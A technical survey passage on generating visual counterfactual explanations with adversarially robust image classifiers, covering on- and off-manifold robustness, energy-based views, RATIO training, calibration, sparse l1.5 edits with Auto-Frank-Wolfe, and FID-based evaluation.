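They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at many strengths of robustness, using l2 adversarial training, randomized smoothing, a penalty on the gradient's length and a penalty on output changes under noise. To estimate the tangent space, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. They added noise of a fixed size either inside this 128-dimensional space or at right angles to it, and measured how far the class probabilities moved. As the training became stronger, the networks passed through three regimes:

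| Regime | Reaction to off-manifold noise | Reaction to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Stronger than on-manifold, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Not readable |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weaker than on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Readable |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Falling | Drops steeply | Less readable again |

The pattern was consistent across the types of training, and accuracy fell along with the response to on-manifold noise, as the penalty argument predicts. The regimes are ranges along a curve, with no fixed numerical boundaries. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that a classifier should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one, and criticise robustness benchmarks for ignoring the difference between on- and off-manifold changes.

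A weaker reaction to off-manifold noise does not by itself show that the gradient lies near the tangent space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, of which 128 lie inside the estimated tangent space and 2,944 outside. If a network reacts equally to small random steps of the same length in both, its ρ₂ is 2,944/3,072, or about 0.96. To reach 1/10, it would have to react about 14 times less to an off-manifold step than to an on-manifold one. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the theory to justify its choice of robust networks. It states that greater robustness off the manifold than on it forces gradients to lie approximately in the tangent space, but the theorem supports this only when the difference is large.

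The evidence for readability comes from the comparison with a diffusion model described in the previous section. The direction taken from that model, called its score, is (D(x, σ) − x) / σ², where D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image x with noise of standard deviation σ. Srinivas and colleagues set σ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for 64 by 64 ImageNet images. They chose the values at which the score looked best, before comparing it with any classifier. But the background also affects how probable an image is, so the score is nonzero there, while the ideal classifier's gradient is zero. A gradient that matched the score perfectly would therefore contradict the second theorem on any dataset with a real distractor.

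They tested the distractor directly on images that paired a handwritten digit with a fixed letter "A", modelled on those of Shah and colleagues. They added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports the hypothesis about robust classifiers, although a letter that never changes is much easier to ignore than the background of a photograph.

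### The classifier as an energy-based model

Another explanation starts from the idea that a classifier contains a rough model of what images look like. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed to read the logits in this way. An energy-based model assigns every image a number, its energy, and lower energy means higher probability. For a classifier, the energies are

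E(x, y) = −(logit of class y)

E(x) = −log(sum over all classes of exp(logit))

where E(x, y) measures how well the image and the class go together, and E(x) measures how typical the image is regardless of class. The usual classification loss is exactly E(x, y) − E(x).

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, used this identity to explain why robust classifiers can generate images. An adversarial example is a point close to a real image with high energy E(x, y) for the correct class. Adversarial training finds such points and lowers their energy, until real images sit in a broad, flat region of low energy. Gradient descent on the energy is then more likely to end near real images. In an ordinary classifier, the low-energy region lies to one side of the real image.

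If this is right, any training that finds high-energy points and lowers their energy should help, even if it finds them with random noise. Zhu and colleagues trained otherwise ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise. At a noise level of 24/255, the classifiers generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. At 16/255 the shape of a ship was visible, and at 8/255 hardly anything was. Accuracy was almost the same at all three levels. Random noise seldom points in the direction that raises the energy most, which would explain why it has to be so strong.

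The energy account has a gap, however, because classification does not determine E(x). Suppose the logits are 5 for "cougar" and 0 for "cheetah". The loss for "cougar" is about 0.007. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the loss and every probability unchanged, but lowers E(x) by 10, which makes the image about 22,000 times more probable according to the model. The added amount can vary arbitrarily from image to image, so the gradients of the logits can too. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) attributes to Srinivas and Fleuret the finding that the gradients of ordinary classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy, and argues that adversarial training prevents this because the attack depends on the gradients. That is only partly true, because the attack follows the gradient of the loss, which depends only on differences between logits. Adversarial training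 therefore constrains E(x) no more than ordinary training does. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, the training updates consistently lowered E(x, y) for adversarial examples, while the changes in E(x) fluctuated around zero.

This affects how to search for a counterfactual. Minimising the loss for a target class lowers E(x, target) − E(x), and it can do so partly by raising E(x), which makes the image less typical. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) observed this in a non-robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*. Targeted attacks based on the loss raised E(x), while attacks that only moved the image away from its correct class lowered it below the level of real photographs. Raising only the target logit avoids the problem. Zhu and colleagues got better pictures that way, and the same mechanism may explain why Kaur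 and colleagues did too.

### Robust classifiers as incomplete image models

Off-manifold robustness is compatible with the energy account because E(x) cancels out when the logits become probabilities. A robust classifier's class probabilities should barely change when an image leaves the manifold, but they can be flat where E(x) is steep. A good energy function has to rise off the manifold, or nothing would pull a noisy image back towards realism. Adversarial training only needs the flat probabilities, not the rise in E(x), so we should expect a robust classifier to be fairly good at adding features to an existing photograph and much worse at making a picture from nothing.

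Results since 2024 fit this expectation. Mirza and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images with a classifier trained with an l-infinity budget. The FID was 357 when they started from random noise, and it improved to 65 when they started from a normal distribution fitted to each class. With a classifier trained with an l2 budget and a start built from the main patterns of variation within each class, they reached 30.7 without any generative training. A counterfactual starts from a real photograph, which is the best possible starting point.

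More robust classifiers do not always produce stronger class features. Mirza and colleagues compared eight published classifiers and found that the more robust ones had smoother energies, meaning that E(x) differed less between an image and its adversarial version. But an older classifier with 49% robust accuracy produced class features in fewer steps than a newer one with 71%, though the older one's images quickly became oversaturated. They suspect the cause is the newer classifier's training loss, which penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. Their follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), shows that the difference in energy between an image and its adversarial version grows when adversarial training overfits, and that generating images with robust classifiers involves a trade-off between quality and variety.

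Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured the average energy difference between CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions as 10.18 for an ordinary classifier and 1.46 for an adversarially trained one. But under the adversarially trained classifier, generated images still had clearly different energies from real ones. When they added training terms that also align these energies, FID fell from 173.5 to 39.7, while robust accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 64.6%. Two classifiers can therefore be almost equally robust but differ greatly in how well they generate images. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the training run without the extra terms collapsed at epoch 41.

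Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, go further with dual adversarial training. One part of the loss is ordinary adversarial training. The other trains the network to give low energy to real images and high energy to artificial ones. The program makes the artificial images by starting from unrelated pictures and adjusting them to lower their energy. As the network improves, these images become harder to tell from real ones. The table gives Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under l2 attacks of size 0.5. RATIO is the method of Augustin and colleagues, which also trains the classifier to stay unconfident on unrelated images.

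| Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 92.43 | 75.73 | 28.41 |
| RATIO | 92.23 | 76.25 | 21.96 |
| Joint energy-based, not adversarial | 92.9 | 40.5 | 38.4 |
| Dual adversarial | 90.72 | 74.65 | 7.57 |

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, dual adversarial training reached an FID of 3.29, compared with 44.46 for standard adversarial training and 3.60 for a well-known latent diffusion model. Its accuracy was 75.8%, about 2.5 points below the standard robust classifier. The same network also generates counterfactuals. In one example, it gave a photograph a 3% probability of showing a bullfrog and a 7% probability of showing a common iguana, and separate edits raised these to 92% and 99%. The realism of the edits comes from the same energy function that classifies the image, since no second model supplied the features.

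However, modelling images better does not always bring a classifier closer to human judgement. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained energy-based classifiers with a weight α from 0 (only classification) to 1 (only modelling the images). They compared maps of the pixels that influenced each network with maps of where people had clicked to mark informative parts of an object. The match was best at α = 0.3 and worse at both ends. This fits the distinction between signal and distractor, since a network that models the whole image must also model the background. These networks were not adversarially trained, so the result supports the hypothesis about perception only indirectly. In five other comparisons with people, the best α also lay between the extremes but was as high as 0.8, so no single α suits every kind of human judgement.

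Yin and colleagues' analysis shows how the two explanations can fit together. At the optimum of their loss, E(x) is 0 for every realistic image, and each logit equals the logarithm of the true class probability. So the network learns which images are realistic but not how common they are. It would classify realistic images as the Bayes-optimal classifier of Srinivas and colleagues does, and the energy would separate them from unrealistic ones.

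## Choosing or training the robust classifier

The most robust classifier does not always produce the best counterfactuals. When Boreiko and colleagues edited CIFAR-10 images with several published classifiers, the one with the highest accuracy under l2 attack (81.7%) produced edits with an FID of 34.9, while another with 79.9% accuracy reached 19.1 (lower is better). A third classifier, trained only to give stable outputs under random noise, had 71.4% accuracy under attack, but its edits showed little of the target class.

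These FID scores average two measurements, one for counterfactuals that start from ordinary test images and one for counterfactuals that start from images outside the training distribution. Boreiko and colleagues included the second because a method that left every ordinary test image unchanged would score very well, as those images are already realistic. Images from outside the training distribution need a visible change before they resemble the target class. They found that the average matched their own impression of the pictures best.

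### Norm and training radius

Boreiko and colleagues trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 seven times to compare training attacks. The table gives the FID of counterfactuals with an l2 budget of 2.5.

| Training attack and radius | Accuracy (%) | FID, test images | FID, unfamiliar images | FID, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.1 | 91.6 | 21.3 | 47.2 | 34.3 |
| l2, 0.25 | 90.8 | 18.2 | 44.7 | 31.4 |
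| l2, 0.5 | 88.8 | 16.3 | 47.1 | 31.7 |
| l2, 0.75 | 84.8 | 15.0 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| l2, 1.0 | 80.6 | 13.7 | 50.1 | 31.9 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 82.8 | 20.2 | 60.7 | 40.5 |
| l1, 12 | 87.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 34.4 |

Judging by eye, they found an l2 radius of 0.1 too small and saw little difference between 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A radius of 1.0 produced more artefacts. Of the seven networks, they preferred the images from the l1 network, although its FID was no better than that of the l2 networks.

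The scores are clear evidence against l-infinity training, which also had less effect on human viewers in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues. This is likely because l-infinity training never includes large changes to a few pixels, which an l2 budget allows. Under l1 attack, which favours such concentrated changes, the l-infinity network's accuracy was only 7.1%, compared with 60.1% for the l1 network.

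The scores are much less useful for choosing the l2 radius. The average barely changes from 0.25 upwards, because edits of test images improve while edits of unfamiliar images get worse. Accuracy falls by ten points between 0.25 and 1.0, which is a better reason to keep the radius small. Augustin and colleagues also question training beyond 1.0 on such small images. Class features already appear within that distance, so the classifier would be trained to give the old label to images that have begun to show another class.

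A radius chosen for small images must be scaled up for larger ones. If a change is spread evenly, its l2 length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528, so the radius grows by a factor of √(150,528 / 3,072) = 7. Augustin and colleagues accordingly replaced their CIFAR-10 radii of 0.25 and 0.5 with 1.75 and 3.5 for 224 by 224 images. The same conversion turns the range from 0.25 to 0.75 into 1.75 to 5.25, which agrees well with tests by Gaziv and colleagues in which a radius of 3 worked better than 1 or 10. The conversion is only a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels are more alike in a large photograph than in a small one.

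### Fine-tuning for several norms

A network that resists one kind of attack can learn to resist others with little extra training. Boreiko and colleagues started with two robust ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one trained against l2 attacks and the other against l-infinity attacks. They trained both further against l1 attacks of size 255 and l-infinity attacks of size 4/255, using three more passes through the training data for the l2 network and one for the l-infinity network. The table gives average FID for edits made under an l1.5 budget and an l2 budget; the l1.5 budget concentrates the changes more.

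| ResNet-50 | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under l2 attack of size 2 (%) | FID, l1.5 edits | FID, l2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 40.1 |
| l2, radius 3 | 57.9 | 45.7 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| l2, fine-tuned | 57.5 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.4 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| l-infinity, fine-tuned | 57.6 | 44.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |

The l2 network improved slightly on l1.5 edits and barely at all on l2 edits. The l-infinity network improved much more and matched the l2 network, but lost nearly five points of accuracy. Both attacks seem necessary, since fine-tuning the l2 network against l1 attacks alone worsened the score of its l2 edits to 19.0.

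It may seem odd that training against l1 and l-infinity attacks should protect against l2 attacks, but for a linear classifier it follows from a short calculation. Let m be the classifier's lead for the correct class and w its weights. It resists every l1 change up to size a if a · max|w| < m, and every l-infinity change up to size b if b · sum|w| < m. Multiplying the two conditions gives

ab · max|w| · sum|w| < m²

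The sum of the squared weights is never larger than max|w| · sum|w|. Therefore √(ab) times the l2 length of w is also less than m, so the classifier resists every l2 change up to √(ab). With a = 255 and b = 4/255, √(ab) is 2. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but the l-infinity network's accuracy under l2 attacks of that size rose from 18.3% to 44.5%.

On CIFAR-10, the same kind of fine-tuning improved the most l2-robust classifier's FID from 34.9 to 26.7 but lowered its accuracy from 94.7% to 90.8%. Its FID was still much worse than the 19.1 reached by the classifier that was trained differently.

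### Unfamiliar images and RATIO

That classifier was trained with RATIO ("Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution"), which Augustin and colleagues designed to solve a problem with adversarial training. Adversarial training controls the classifier's output only within a small distance of each training image. A search that starts from an image unlike the training data, or moves far enough from one that resembles it, can therefore make the classifier confident before any feature of the target class is visible.

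RATIO adds a second part to the training objective:

minimise over θ:  the average over training images of [ max over z within ε₁ of x of L(y, f(z)) ] + λ · the average over unrelated images of [ max over z within ε₂ of x of L(u, f(z)) ]

The first part is ordinary adversarial training with the correct label y. In the second part, u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10%. The program searches around each unrelated image for the point where the classifier's output is furthest from uniform, then trains the classifier to produce a uniform output there. The weight λ is the expected number of unfamiliar images for each familiar one.

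For CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues took the unrelated images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset collected from the web. They set ε₂ to 1 and ε₁ to either 0.25 or 0.5. The table compares the results, with robust accuracy measured at an l2 size of 0.5.

| Training and ε₁ | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Detection, unaltered | Detection, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
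| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 |

The detection score is the percentage of pairs in which the classifier is more confident about a CIFAR-10 test image than about an unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50. The worst-case score is measured after a search has raised the classifier's confidence in the unfamiliar image as far as it can within an l2 distance of 1. Adversarial training alone at a radius of 0.25 scores 42.0, which is below chance, while RATIO at the same radius scores 84.3. The worst case matters here because a counterfactual search also deliberately raises confidence.

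RATIO also improved robustness on familiar images, although its second part never uses them. With a radius of 0.25, it matched the robust accuracy of adversarial training with a radius of 0.5 and was 2.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of training images and to the network learning not to change its confidence in response to irrelevant details.

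The benefit for counterfactuals is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues found that RATIO's edits were very similar to those from adversarial training at 0.5. On photographs of house numbers, RATIO's edits had far fewer artefacts than those of an adversarially trained network with almost the same robustness. On Restricted ImageNet, no method was clearly better. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, RATIO and the fine-tuned classifier had almost the same FID on test images (12.2 and 11.9), and RATIO's whole advantage came from unfamiliar images (26.0 against 41.2). At least some of those unfamiliar images may have come from the collection RATIO trains on, which would favour it.

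Networks from dual adversarial training generate more realistic images than RATIO networks, but Yin and colleagues found them generally worse at detecting unfamiliar images. RATIO may be the better choice when the classifier must also flag unfamiliar images.

### Making confidences comparable

A caption such as "cheetah, 90%" may not mean that the picture contains strong evidence of a cheetah, because the same confidence can mean different things for different networks. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

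Robust training changes how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. When Boreiko and colleagues compared l2 radii, networks trained with radii up to 0.5 were overconfident, and those trained with radii of 0.75 and 1.0 were underconfident. RATIO networks are especially underconfident on familiar images because they are trained to be undecided on half of their training images. Before correction, RATIO with a radius of 0.25 had a calibration error of 26.1%, compared with 4.3% for adversarial training at the same radius.

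Both groups correct this with temperature scaling. They divide all logits by a single number T before converting them into probabilities, and choose T to minimise the calibration error on held-out images. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues obtained T = 0.43 for RATIO at 0.25 and T = 1.39 for adversarial training at 0.25.

Suppose that there are only two classes and that the cheetah logit exceeds the cougar logit by 2 in both networks. Without correction, both assign cheetah a probability of 88%. After correction, the lead becomes 2 / 0.43 ≈ 4.7 for RATIO and 2 / 1.39 ≈ 1.4 for the other network, so the probabilities are 99% and 81%. The correction also matters if the search stops at a fixed confidence. Both networks need a lead of 2.2 to reach 90% without correction, but with it RATIO needs only 0.9 and the other network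 3.1. Without correction, the search would therefore alter RATIO's images much more than necessary.

Yin and colleagues compared counterfactuals at similar confidence. At about 89%, RATIO needed a budget of 8 and had an FID of 43.18, while their own network needed 4 and had an FID of 25.53. If these confidences are uncorrected, RATIO's underconfidence may explain part of the difference in budget. Their networks are well calibrated on CIFAR-10 but overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

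Even a calibrated network's confidences may be misleading for edited images, because calibration uses ordinary test images and a counterfactual search selects for high confidence. When Augustin and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 test images with an equal number of unrelated, randomly labeled images, the calibration error of an adversarially trained network rose from 1.1% to 24.2%. Calibration makes comparisons between networks fairer, but the confidence shown under a counterfactual is still not the probability that a person would see the target class.

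### The accuracy cost, then and now

Boreiko and colleagues (2022) generated their ImageNet counterfactuals with a fine-tuned robust ResNet-50 that had an accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The two classifiers must therefore disagree on at least 18.5% of the images. For those images, counterfactuals from the robust classifier explain a decision that the ordinary one did not make.

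The loss of accuracy from robust training has since shrunk. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust ones were on average 8.52 points less accurate. Their mean accuracy rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those from 2024, the newest on the leaderboard. The most robust, a large transformer, reached 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under l-infinity attacks of size 4/255. But the best ordinary classifier reached 91.0%, so a robust network is still a poor substitute for the strongest classifiers in use.

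These leaderboard networks are also trained against l-infinity attacks, so they are doubtful candidates for counterfactuals. Yin and colleagues tested one, a large convolutional network called ConvNeXt-L with 78.25% accuracy. Its accuracy under l2 attacks of size 3 was only 33.38%. When they used it to generate images, it got its best FID with zero steps, so following its gradient apparently did not improve the starting images. Dual adversarial training raised its accuracy under the l2 attack to 56.40%, and the resulting network made the bullfrog and iguana counterfactuals. On unaltered images, it is still about as accurate as the ordinary ResNet-50 of 2022. A recent robust network can be both fairly accurate and useful for counterfactuals, but it may need further training first.

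The network with the highest robust accuracy may not categorize images the way people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a test of four robust ImageNet classifiers with 71.0% to 79.7% accuracy. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 images that two of the classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, then asked 60 people to choose between those classes. Each classifier matched a participant's answer on about half of the images made to produce disagreement between it and another classifier, while the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's answer about 86% of the time.

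None of the four robust classifiers agreed with people noticeably more often than the others, although their accuracy under attack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Their average agreement had to be near 50%, because whenever one classifier in a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed. On the same pictures, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult, so these figures do not describe ordinary photographs. But a counterfactual search also looks for images near the boundary between two classes, where such disagreements matter most.

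## Generating the counterfactual directly in the pixels

With a suitable robust classifier, such as the fine-tuned ResNet-50 of the previous section, a program can make a counterfactual by changing pixel values alone. There is no image generator to supply features, so everything in the picture comes from the original photograph or from the classifier's gradient. The program maximises the log-probability of the target class within a perturbation budget. Augustin and colleagues used this method in 2020 with l2 budgets. Two years later, Boreiko and colleagues changed both the distance and the search to produce what are now known as sparse visual counterfactuals. The procedure has four steps:

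1. Choose a target class that is not too far from the original. Boreiko and colleagues group ImageNet classes with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. A fig can then become a strawberry, a pineapple or a pomegranate, which are all edible fruit. For a misclassified photograph, the correct class is a natural target.
2. Fix a distance and a budget. Boreiko and colleagues use an l1.5 budget of 50 for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-10.
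3. Search for the image with the highest target probability inside the budget, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Run the search from several starting points and keep the best result.
4. Repeat the search with larger budgets and show the results side by side, each with its calibrated probability.

The last step is needed because no single budget suits every photograph. Some need only a small change, while others need a large change of colour or shape. Augustin and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 edits with l2 budgets from 0.5 to 3. Boreiko and colleagues think it best to let users vary the budget and watch the picture change.

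The target can also be the class the classifier already predicts. The edit then shows what would make the classifier more confident, which can be useful when a correct prediction has a suspiciously low probability.

### Why a budget is easier to interpret than a weight

The alternative is to subtract a weighted distance from the log-probability. How far the image moves then depends on how steeply the log-probability rises, which differs between images and classifiers. Suppose moving an image by a distance t raises the log-probability by a·t, and the penalty is λt². The best distance is then t = a/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, an image with slope a = 1 moves by 5 and an image with slope a = 4 moves by 20, so the weight alone doesn't determine the size of the edit. A budget of 12 limits both images to a distance of at most 12, whatever their slopes.

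Boreiko and colleagues had this difficulty when they tried a weighted l1.5 penalty in a diffusion-based method. A weight of 0.2 worked best for turning a cougar into a cheetah, but gave nothing meaningful for turning a fig into a pineapple. The fig needed a weight of 0.025, and no setting they tried worked well for turning a coral reef into a valley.

Because the program maximises the probability, it usually keeps changing the image after the decision has flipped, until it has used up the budget. An edit made with a large budget is therefore not the smallest change that would alter the decision. The series of budgets partly makes up for this, because the smallest budget that flips the decision gives an estimate of the change needed.

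### How the distance shapes the edit

Boreiko and colleagues found that l2 edits of ImageNet photographs change the whole picture, including background unrelated to the object. Edits with an l1 budget are instead extremely sparse, but they give single pixels unnatural, extreme colours. The l1.5 distance is a compromise between the two.

An image with two pixel values and a gradient of (3, 1) shows why. Raising the first value helps three times as much as raising the second. If we ignore the limits on pixel values and treat the classifier as linear, the best change to each value is proportional to the size of its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). The table gives the best step for a budget of 1.

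| Distance | Power | Best step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 3:1 |
| l1.5 | 2 | (0.98, 0.11) | 9:1 |
| l1 | no finite power | (1, 0) | first value only |

The difference matters more in a photograph because the background is large. Suppose an animal covers a tenth of the picture, and the gradient is 3 everywhere on the animal and 1 everywhere else. The background then receives 75% of the total change under l2, 50% under l1.5, and none under l1.

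Real gradients are not uniform, however, and an l1 step uses the budget on the few values with the largest gradients. It pushes each one to 0 or 1 before moving on to the next. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, so pushing one of them to its limit produces a strongly coloured dot.

The budgets are hard to compare because each distance has its own scale. The next table converts the ImageNet budgets of Boreiko and colleagues for a 224 by 224 colour image. It gives the largest possible change to each value if the program spreads the budget evenly over all 150,528 values, and the number of values it could instead change from 0 to 1.

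| Budget | Spread evenly | Values that can change by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| l2, 12 | 7.9 grey levels | 144 |
| l1.5, 50 | 4.5 grey levels | 354 |
| l1, 400 | 0.7 grey levels | 400 |

Compared with the l2 budget, the l1.5 budget allows weaker changes across the whole picture and stronger local ones. The comparison is reasonably fair because the l1.5 edits had an average l2 length of 11.0, close to the l2 budget of 12.

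To test where the changes fall, Boreiko and colleagues used 2,048 ImageNet photographs in which the outline of a single object is known. Only 57% of the change in l2 edits lay on the object. They also took the pixels that accounted for 95% of each edit and divided their overlap with the object by the combined area of the two. The average was 0.05 for l1, 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2. The l1 edits scored low because they changed too little of the object. The small gap between l1.5 and l2 suggests that the l1.5 distance reduces background changes but does not eliminate them.

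In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) compared l1 and l2 penalties on edits to faces, using a diffusion model to filter out noise. The l1 penalty gave sparser, more local edits, and the l2 penalty gave broader ones. They conclude that the better choice depends on the attribute, since a smile occupies a small part of the face while signs of age are spread over much of it.

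### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

The usual search method, projected gradient descent, projects the image back into the allowed region after each step. For an l2 constraint, this only means scaling down the change to the image. An efficient projection method also exists for l1, but none was available for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection because it keeps the image inside the allowed region, and called their version Auto-Frank-Wolfe.

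In each round, the program computes the gradient g of the target's log-probability at the current image. It then treats the classifier as linear and finds the best image s in the whole allowed region:

maximise over s:  g · s,  with d(x₀, s) ≤ ε and every pixel value between 0 and 1

Boreiko and colleagues prove that for p > 1 the solution changes each value of the original image by

change of value i = min[ rᵢ, (|gᵢ| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1)) ], up or down according to the sign of gᵢ

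Here rᵢ is how far value i can change before it reaches 0 or 1. The program uses the same μ for all values and chooses it so that the changes together use up the budget. It can find μ quickly by sorting the values of μ at which pixel values reach their limits. If the budget is large enough for every pixel value to reach its limit, no μ is needed.

Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks ignored the pixel limits and cut off any excess afterwards, which wastes budget. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1), the l1.5 budget is 0.5, and the original pixel values are 0.8 and 0.3. Without limits, the best changes are 0.49 and 0.05. The first value can rise by only 0.2, so cutting off the excess leaves changes of 0.2 and 0.05 and an expected gain of 3 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65. The exact solution gives the unused budget to the second value, so the changes are 0.2 and 0.41 and the expected gain is 1.01. In Boreiko and colleagues'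 experiments on CIFAR-10, the exact solution gave a small but consistent improvement.

The classifier is not really linear, so the program moves only part of the way towards s:

new image = (1 − η) · current image + η · s

Both images lie in the allowed region, which is convex, so every mixture of them lies there too. With η = 0.25, for example, the new image is three quarters current edit and one quarter new proposal. The final image is therefore a blend of many linear solutions, so the 9:1 ratio above describes each proposal but not necessarily the final image.

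The step size in round k is η = M / (2 + √k), where M starts at 2. The first step, at k = 0, is therefore 1, which moves the image all the way to the first proposal. If M stayed at 2, the step would be 0.29 at k = 25. The paper's appendix instead gives M / √(k + 2), which would make the first step 1.41 and could take the image outside the allowed region. Implementations should therefore use the first formula.

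The program also reduces M when progress slows. The rule comes from Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to need no manual step size. The program checks its progress after 22% of the rounds and then at shorter and shorter intervals. In a search of 75 rounds, the first checks come after rounds 17, 31 and 43. It reduces the step size in either of two cases:

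- Fewer than 75% of the rounds since the last check raised the objective.
- The best result has not improved since the last check, and the program did not reduce the step size then.

Auto-PGD halves the step size, while Auto-Frank-Wolfe multiplies M by 0.75. After each reduction, the search resumes from the best image so far. Long early steps explore the allowed region, and shorter later steps refine the best image. Auto-PGD is still a standard tool, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it to test robustness.

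Boreiko and colleagues ran Auto-Frank-Wolfe for 75 rounds from each of five random starts, which takes 375 gradient computations per picture, and kept the image with the highest target probability. They compared it with Frank-Wolfe searches that used fixed or steadily shrinking step sizes. On ImageNet, Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached the highest average log-probability with 75 rounds and the second highest with 25 and 125, without any tuning. Auto-PGD also works with an l2 budget, and there it reached only slightly higher probabilities over 10,000 counterfactuals. Auto-Frank-Wolfe is therefore useful mainly for distances other than l2.

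### Realism scores and unchanged images

Boreiko and colleagues measured realism with FID, whose formula is

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr[ Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features that a standard network computes for the two sets of images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together. Unchanged images score well because both terms are 0 when the evaluator compares them with the same photographs. Farid and colleagues also warn that FID strongly favours methods that barely alter the pixels.

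The table shows how much this matters on ImageNet. The first three rows show edits made with the fine-tuned robust ResNet-50, and the last row shows edits made with an ordinary ResNet-50. The familiar images are ImageNet test photographs, with the second most likely class as the target. The unfamiliar images come from two collections of difficult images outside the usual distribution, and their target classes come from a group of classifiers.

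| Edit | FID, familiar | FID, unfamiliar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, l1 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| Robust, l1.5 | 6.9 | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Robust, l2 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary, l1.5 | 9.4 | 50.3 | 29.8 |

On familiar images, the ordinary network's edits score slightly better than the robust network's l1 edits, despite containing no meaningful features of the target class. On unfamiliar images, they score much worse than all three of the robust network's sets of edits.

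Jeanneret and colleagues proposed a different remedy, split FID. They divide the photographs into two sets, edit one set and compare the results with the other, so that no edited image is compared with its own original. They repeat this ten times and average the scores. For one set of face edits that changed a classifier's decision about smiling, FID was 3.21 and split FID was 20.2. The correction can also reverse a ranking. For edits that changed apparent age, their l2 method was better than an earlier diffusion method on FID (16.4 against 18.7) but slightly worse on split FID (28.2 against 27.8).

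Split FID removes the advantage a method gains from sharing pixels with the comparison set, but a method can still score well by leaving the photographs unedited, since real photographs in one set resemble those in the other. Any realism score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether features of the target class have appeared.

Even with both kinds of images, FID is only slightly better for l1.5 edits than for l2 edits. This lead also depends on the classifier, since the same robust ResNet-50 had a slightly better average with l2 edits before fine-tuning. The scores are clear evidence against l1 but weak evidence for preferring l1.5 to l2.

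### What viewers thought

Boreiko and colleagues also asked 18 volunteers to judge edits of 94 images. The volunteers were machine-learning researchers who did not work on visual counterfactuals and had not seen the images before. For each image, they saw the l1, l1.5 and l2 versions and marked which looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several versions or none.

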